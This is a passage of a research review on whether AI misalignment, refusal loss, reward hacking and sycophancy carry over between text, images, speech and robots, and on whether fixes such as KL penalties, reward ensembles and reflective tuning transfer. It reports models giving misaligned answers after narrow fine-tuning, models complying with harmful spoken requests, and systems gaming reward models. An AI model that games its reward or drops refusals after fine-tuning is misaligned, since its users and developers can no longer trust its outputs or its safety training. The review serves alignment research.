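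Gemma3-4B has far fewer than 200 billion parameters, but insecure code is a fairly weak trigger. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on other harmful data, such as bad medical advice. These models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% after training on insecure code, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A commenter on the paper attributes the stronger effect to the similarity between the training and test data, which were both English questions and answers. If moving from code to English prose weakens the effect that much, moving from pictures to text could plausibly weaken it too.

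The usual measurements are also unreliable. Betley and colleagues' best-known result used eight questions that they chose after seeing interesting answers to them. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these questions about 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time on the 48 questions fixed in advance. The essay *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model counted as emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless datasets, and argues that the standard method overstates the effect.

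Answer length can mislead researchers as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage produced emergent misalignment. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to cure it, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. This result casts more doubt on quick remedies than on emergent misalignment, which the researchers reproduced.

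### From text training to spoken requests

The closest evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from text to another modality, concerns the loss of refusals. This is narrower than emergent misalignment because the user still has to ask for something harmful. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless questions and answers, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests read aloud by a speech synthesizer. They trained one copy of each model on recordings and another on transcripts of the same recordings. The table shows compliance after training on the quarter of the data whose wording was closest to the harmful requests.

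| Model | Before training | After text training | After audio training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

Text training therefore changed how both models handled speech, but in opposite directions. Both contain the same 7-billion-parameter language model, so its size and original training don't explain the difference. Roh and colleagues think the cause is how the audio encoder, which processes the sound, connects to the language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output before passing it to the language model. Qwen2.5-Omni passes it on almost unchanged, which may keep its representations of speech and text closer together, so that damage from text training also affects how it handles speech.

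That explanation is plausible but rests on two models that also differ in other ways. Individual results also vary a lot. A third model, Kimi-Audio, complied with 5% of harmful requests after training on a random quarter of the same recordings, 3% after training on half, and 33% after training on three-quarters. A gap of 7 percentage points, like the one between text and audio training in Qwen2.5-Omni, could easily be due to chance.

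The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. Training left the audio encoder untouched, so the change had to come from later parts. They defined a refusal direction from the original model's activations $\mathbf{h}_x$ on each harmful request $x$:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbf{h}_x - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbf{h}_x,$$

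where $\mathcal{R}$ contains the requests that the model refused and $\mathcal{C}$ those it complied with. In Audio Flamingo 3, audio training greatly reduced activity along this direction in the later layers, while text training on the closest quarter of the data left it nearly unchanged, which matches the table. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training reduced it. But the original Qwen2.5-Omni complied with only one of the 520 requests, so its refusal direction depends heavily on a single example.

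### Does good behavior carry over?

Developers do much of their safety training in text and want it to carry over to images and speech. When Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned language models on good answers for a single topic and task, misalignment usually fell to almost zero on a much broader set of text prompts. They did not test whether the improvement would carry over to other modalities.

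The ability to recognize harmful material seems to carry over across modalities. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge whether text, images, video or audio are safe. They repeated the training with one modality left out and tested the classifier on the omitted modality. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that were harmful.

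| Modality tested | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The paper gives averages of 81.8 and 79.4, although the rows average 77.5 and 75.8. Either way, leaving a modality out of training lowered the average by only about 2 points. The larger of the two starting models scored 56.3 on images before this training, so most of the improvement on images probably came from other modalities. Much of it may have come from video, because a video is a series of images. Scores on audio were slightly higher when it was left out because the comparison included a classifier trained without text. That classifier did worse on spoken versions of written prompts, which suggests that training on harmful text helps a classifier with the same words in speech.

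Roh and colleagues conclude that their audio models still detected harmful requests after fine-tuning but stopped refusing them. *VoxSafeBench*, a test of speech models, shows a related gap. Models often recognize the relevant norm in text but don't apply it when the deciding clue is in the sound, as when a child's voice asks how to change a ceiling light bulb.

Output modality seems to matter too. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with requests designed to produce harmful pictures or text. Twelve could respond to a written prompt with either a picture or text, and 11 of those produced harmful pictures more often than harmful text. GPT-5 produced harmful output for 26.4% of picture requests and 6.2% of text requests. The pattern weakens when the comparison also includes tasks such as editing pictures and answering questions about them. On a simple average across tasks,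 three open models (Nexus-GEN, OmniGen2 and UniWorld-V1) were less safe when producing text than when producing pictures.

These figures don't directly show whether misbehavior carries over between modalities. The picture and text requests had different harmful targets, so one set may have been harder to refuse. The result for Gemini combines one Google model for pictures with another for text. A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers because it is unable to do the task. The open model Show-o gave no harmful answers to questions about images, but its average risk rating was 1.00 on a scale where a refusal scores 0 and a harmless answer scores 1, so it almost never refused and probably couldn't do what the requests asked.

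Most of GPT-5's refusals in text tasks came from the model itself, but in picture tasks all refusals by GPT-5 and Gemini came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned nothing. Refusals of picture requests may therefore depend on a separate filter and only slightly on what the model learned to refuse in text. Testing this would require access to the models without their filters.

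### The missing experiments

A better test would keep the content the same and change only the modality. Researchers could train one copy of a model on harmful answers about photographs and another on the same answers about written descriptions, then test both copies on matching prompts of each kind. They would also need controls trained on safe answers. For the copies trained on photographs, carry-over to text would be

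$$\frac{m_{\text{text}}^{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{text}}^{\text{safe}}}{m_{\text{image}}^{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{image}}^{\text{safe}}},$$

where $m$ is the misalignment score on each kind of prompt after training on harmful or safe answers. A value of 0 would mean that nothing carried over, and 1 that the misbehavior was equally strong in text.

An easier check could reuse the rank-8 model that Gulati and Raval already trained. It hardly misbehaved on text-only prompts, so a researcher could attach an irrelevant photograph to each of those prompts and run them again. If the score jumped, adding a picture would be enough to trigger the misbehavior. If it stayed near 1, the original gap probably came from the different questions.

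A model's activations may also help predict where misbehavior will spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning language models shifted the activations of test and training prompts more similarly when those activations overlapped more. If that holds in multimodal models, misbehavior learned from pictures should spread most to written prompts that the model represents similarly to those pictures.

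Nobody seems to have tested whether training a unified model on harmful text makes it draw harmful pictures in response to harmless prompts. Edits to such models' factual knowledge mostly did not carry over to their pictures, which suggests that the effect of harmful text training might also be weak there. A test in speech should examine the tone of voice as well as the words. If a model writes its answer and then reads it aloud, it will speak any harmful words it wrote, but a hostile tone would have to spread in some other way.

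It would also be worth testing whether reward hacking in pictures affects text. Hong and colleagues' Janus-Pro can answer questions as well as draw, so a researcher could give it a standard set of written questions before and after it learns to over-saturate its pictures. Betley and colleagues' security-class result suggests that little would change, because bright colors aren't a sign of bad intentions. But Rao and colleagues cite a finding by Woodruff that training a language model on aesthetic preferences can cause emergent misalignment.

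Results from robots would be the hardest to interpret. Many robot policies start from a vision-language model, so researchers could train that model on harmful advice before teaching it to move, then check whether the robot acts dangerously. But a robot that behaved normally might only be repeating memorized movements, as many current policies do. The test would therefore need a policy that reliably follows unfamiliar instructions, and tasks in which a harmful action is as easy to perform as a safe one.

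## Do fixes found in one modality work in another?

Researchers have run few direct tests of whether alignment failures transfer between modalities. Testing fixes can also reveal whether failures share a cause, because a fix aimed at that cause should work in every affected modality. Fixes tried on language models and other systems include penalties for moving away from the base policy, combinations of rewards, and training against sycophancy.

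### What does a KL penalty protect?

Gao and colleagues trained language models with KL penalties of different strengths and found that the penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the base policy. Stopping an unpenalized run early would have had much the same effect. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

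In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that a penalty is not equivalent to early stopping for images, which looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a penalty, then measured quality on a separate set of prompts. In the table, DeQA is an automatic score for picture quality.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score before and after | DeQA | ImageReward |
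|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

Both results can hold because the language study compares policies at equal KL divergence from the base policy, while the image study compares them at equal task score. Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty raises the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This happens because the exponential formula gives the policy with the highest proxy reward at that divergence. Penalized training can therefore reach a given proxy reward while staying closer to the base policy.

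The same penalty can look useless in a comparison at equal KL divergence and valuable in one at equal proxy reward. For example, unpenalized training might reach some proxy reward only at four times the KL divergence where the gold reward peaks, while penalized training reaches it at the peak. By Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the unpenalized policy would then keep 61% of the peak gain in gold reward, and the penalized policy would keep all of it.

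The studies also differ in that a higher proxy reward had no value of its own in the language experiment, while a higher GenEval score does, because users want images with the number of objects they asked for. Even if early stopping preserved picture quality equally well, it would leave the model worse at drawing the right number of objects.

A conflict would remain only if penalized and unpenalized image models differed in quality at the same distance from the base model. Liu and colleagues can't settle this, because they compared models with the same task score. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both KL divergence and quality on prompts unlike those used in training. Quality rose and then fell as training continued, as in language, and the methods that stayed closer to the base model usually did less damage. But on the image model FLUX.2, the paper reports less damage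 from one version of its method than from the standard method with the same sampler, even though that version ended almost three times as far from the base model. Distance may therefore not determine quality in images as it did in language. However, the paper compared training algorithms, not runs with and without a penalty.

The penalty also protects different qualities under different rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, removing the penalty hardly changed the DeQA quality score (4.16 without it, 4.22 with it), but the pictures converged on a single style. They suspect that PickScore overlaps with their quality measures. A penalty failed to prevent padded audio in speech and repeated chords in music. Even when such a broad fix works in two modalities, it is weak evidence that the failures share a cause.

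### Penalizing only suspicious outputs

An ordinary penalty also holds back good outputs. GARDO, which He and colleagues published in December 2025, applies the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks unreliable. For each picture $x$, it computes

$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\right),$$

where each $w$ is the share of the current batch that the picture beats on that score. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy, but only 30% and 40% on the other two scores, gets an uncertainty of 0.60. Penalizing roughly the most uncertain 10% was enough to prevent most of the damage.

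GARDO also periodically resets the penalty's reference point to the current policy, so that it doesn't tie training to the original model. It gives extra weight to above-average pictures that differ from others for the same prompt. The table shows results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. HPSv3 is a recent version of the human preference score.

| Version | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
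|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of unpenalized training and recovered most of the quality that such training lost. Liu and colleagues had already reached 0.95 on GenEval with an ordinary penalty by training longer, so GARDO's main advantage is speed. HPSv3 is a fairer test than ImageReward because ImageReward helps decide what GARDO penalizes. GARDO's HPSv3 score ended slightly below the base model's, so if HPSv3 is the true reward, the run still counts as reward hacking under He and colleagues' own definition.

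### Why don't reward models correct each other?

Language-model researchers have also tried distrusting outputs on which reward models disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

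To imitate disagreement among human raters, the researchers mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 samples, the plain average led to overoptimization, but the two cautious scores did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered performance.

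Later work was less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit by splitting each reward model's error into a shared part and an individual part:

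$$r_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y).$$

Here $q$ is the output's true quality, $c$ is the error that all the reward models share, and $u_j$ is the error of model $j$ alone. Averaging the scores shrinks the individual errors, but neither averaging nor taking the lowest score removes $c$, because it is part of every score. Disagreement between the models depends only on the individual errors, so an output that every model overrates by the same amount gets a high score and is not flagged.

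If all $J$ reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as the average of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five reward models are worth five if $\rho$ is zero, about 1.7 if it is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. Adding more models helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number are worth only two. Nor can any analysis of the scores alone reveal the shared error, because the same scores would appear if the outputs really were that good. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a measurement in a simulator.

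The members of a language ensemble all predict the same preferences, so combining them mainly removes random error. Image developers often combine rewards that measure different qualities, so that one reward can cover what another leaves out. For example, none of five object detectors would penalize an empty background, but a preference score might.

Mixing rewards still fails when none of them penalizes the flaw. Hong et al. combined HPS with an object detector and got over-saturated pictures, because HPS scored vivid color highly and the detector did not penalize it. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS worked better because it measured something HPS did not. Mixing rewards can also slow learning. When He et al. used a reward of 80% text accuracy, 10% Aesthetic Score and 10% ImageReward, the model learned text rendering much more slowly than with GARDO.

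GARDO's uncertainty measure has the same weakness as an ensemble. One of its two auxiliary scores, the Aesthetic Score, was higher for the flawed pictures in Hong and colleagues' test. If the proxy also overrated a picture of a distorted body, GARDO might not penalize that picture. The method should work best for rewards such as GenEval, which measure something quite different from the auxiliary scores. It may help less with PickScore, whose errors are more likely to match those of the auxiliary scores.

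### Can a model resist bad advice and still accept good advice?

Pi and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on misleading remarks paired with correct answers. The resulting models came close to ignoring their users, which prevents sycophancy but also keeps a model from learning from corrections. They compared this plain fine-tuning with a method they call reflective tuning. The table shows how often a wrong opinion made a model abandon a correct answer, and how often a correct opinion made it fix a wrong one.

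| Model | Training | Abandoned a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | original | 13.00% | 34.39% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 6.18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | reflective tuning | 3.47% | 28.86% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | original | 19.34% | 41.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | plain fine-tuning | 0.55% | 2.17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | reflective tuning | 6.61% | 25.2% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL's total score on the test ranged from 1,261 when the user suggested a wrong answer to 2,025 when the user suggested the right one. After plain fine-tuning, the model had mostly learned to disregard the user, and its score stayed between 1,736 and 1,794 whatever the user said.

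Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues got a better result with audio by fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on 5,000 examples. The model became less likely to abandon correct answers and more likely to accept corrections. It resisted misleading remarks better in every type of test, and two other audio models also became more resistant.

The training data are a likely explanation. In the audio study, 3,750 examples taught the model to resist a misleading remark and 1,250 taught it to accept a correction. Pi and colleagues describe their plain fine-tuning data as containing only misleading remarks. A model could get all of those examples right by ignoring the user, but it would get a quarter of the audio examples wrong that way.

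But mixed data may not be enough. Reflective tuning used both misleading and corrective remarks, and also taught the model to describe the picture, consider whether the user was right, and then answer. When Pi and colleagues removed the middle step, Qwen2-VL accepted only 10.22% of corrections. The audio training also included written reasoning, although the model learned only from the final answers. Both successful methods combined mixed data with reasoning, and neither study shows how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by training four versions of a model in each modality, with and without corrections and with and without reasoning.

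Prompting worked less consistently. Asking Qwen2-VL to follow the reflective steps without training raised its acceptance of corrections to 60%, but the model also abandoned correct answers 35% of the time. Prompts moderately reduced sycophancy in several of the audio tests but did little for corrections. The studies used different prompts, so the difference in results may not be due to modality.

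Similar training has worked for both pictures and sounds, but this is only modest evidence that the failures share a cause, because training on examples that closely resemble the test can suppress a behavior whether it comes from deference, weak perception or reliance on text. A stronger test would train a model to resist misleading remarks about pictures and then measure how it responds to misleading remarks about sounds.

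### How independent are the modalities?

Similar failures in different modalities count as separate evidence only if the systems are reasonably independent, but many share parts. Reward models for images, video and robots often start from vision-language models, and developers tend to choose from the same few public ones. PickScore, the Aesthetic Score and earlier versions of HPS all build on CLIP. If a vision-language model is poor at telling which of two similar objects an instruction names, an image reward model and a robot reward model built on it could both inherit that weakness.

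Training algorithms overlap too. Gao et al. and Coste et al. used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRPO borrows PPO's clipping rule. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed Flow-GRPO, covering images, video, speech, 3D objects and robots.

When models in different modalities are trained with the same algorithm, a fault in that algorithm could be mistaken for a general law. GRPO usually divides each output's advantage over its group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a meaningless difference in reward can affect training as much as a large one. In groups of two, the size of the difference has no effect. When He and colleagues removed this division from a text-rendering run, the HPSv3 score rose from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the base model's 9.70. The division therefore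 contributed to the damage in that run but explains only a small part of it.

Jie Liu and Jiajun Liang co-wrote the papers that introduced Flow-GRPO, GARDO, GRPO-Guard and VideoReward, and the first three report experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups using different models.

Shared parts can't explain every similarity between modalities. OpenAI's simulated robot learned to block the camera in 2017, before GRPO existed and without a reward model built on a pretrained vision-language model. Speech recognizers and predictors of audio quality also differ a lot from image rewards, and best-of-N selection can exploit a reward without any training algorithm. These cases support the broad claim that optimizing an imperfect reward causes trouble in many modalities, but they give less support to narrower claims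 about how quickly quality declines or which fix will work.

### A cleaner comparison

Researchers could isolate the effect of modality by using the same generator, training algorithm and reward flaw for text and images. Janus-Pro would be a convenient generator because it produces both as tokens, so the same algorithm and KL divergence calculation could apply to both.

They could then plant a known flaw by adding 0.2 to the reward of any story or picture that contains a red object. If 15% of the base model's outputs in each modality contained a red object, and red objects were otherwise unrelated to the reward, the exponential formula would predict a rise to 57% in both at $\beta = 10$. Because the flaw and the intended pressure would be the same in both modalities, a difference in the results would suggest that the model represents or learns the two modalities differently. The gold reward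 would be the score without the bonus, so they wouldn't need to rely on another judge to detect the planted flaw.

The same setup could test remedies. Researchers could compare penalized and unpenalized training at equal KL divergence and again at equal proxy reward. They could also train against the lowest score from five reward models that can differ only in whether they include the bonus for red objects. This should remove the incentive for red objects if even one model lacks the bonus, and have no effect on it if all five include it. Repeating the experiment with a diffusion model and another training algorithm would show which results depend on the shared model type and algorithm.
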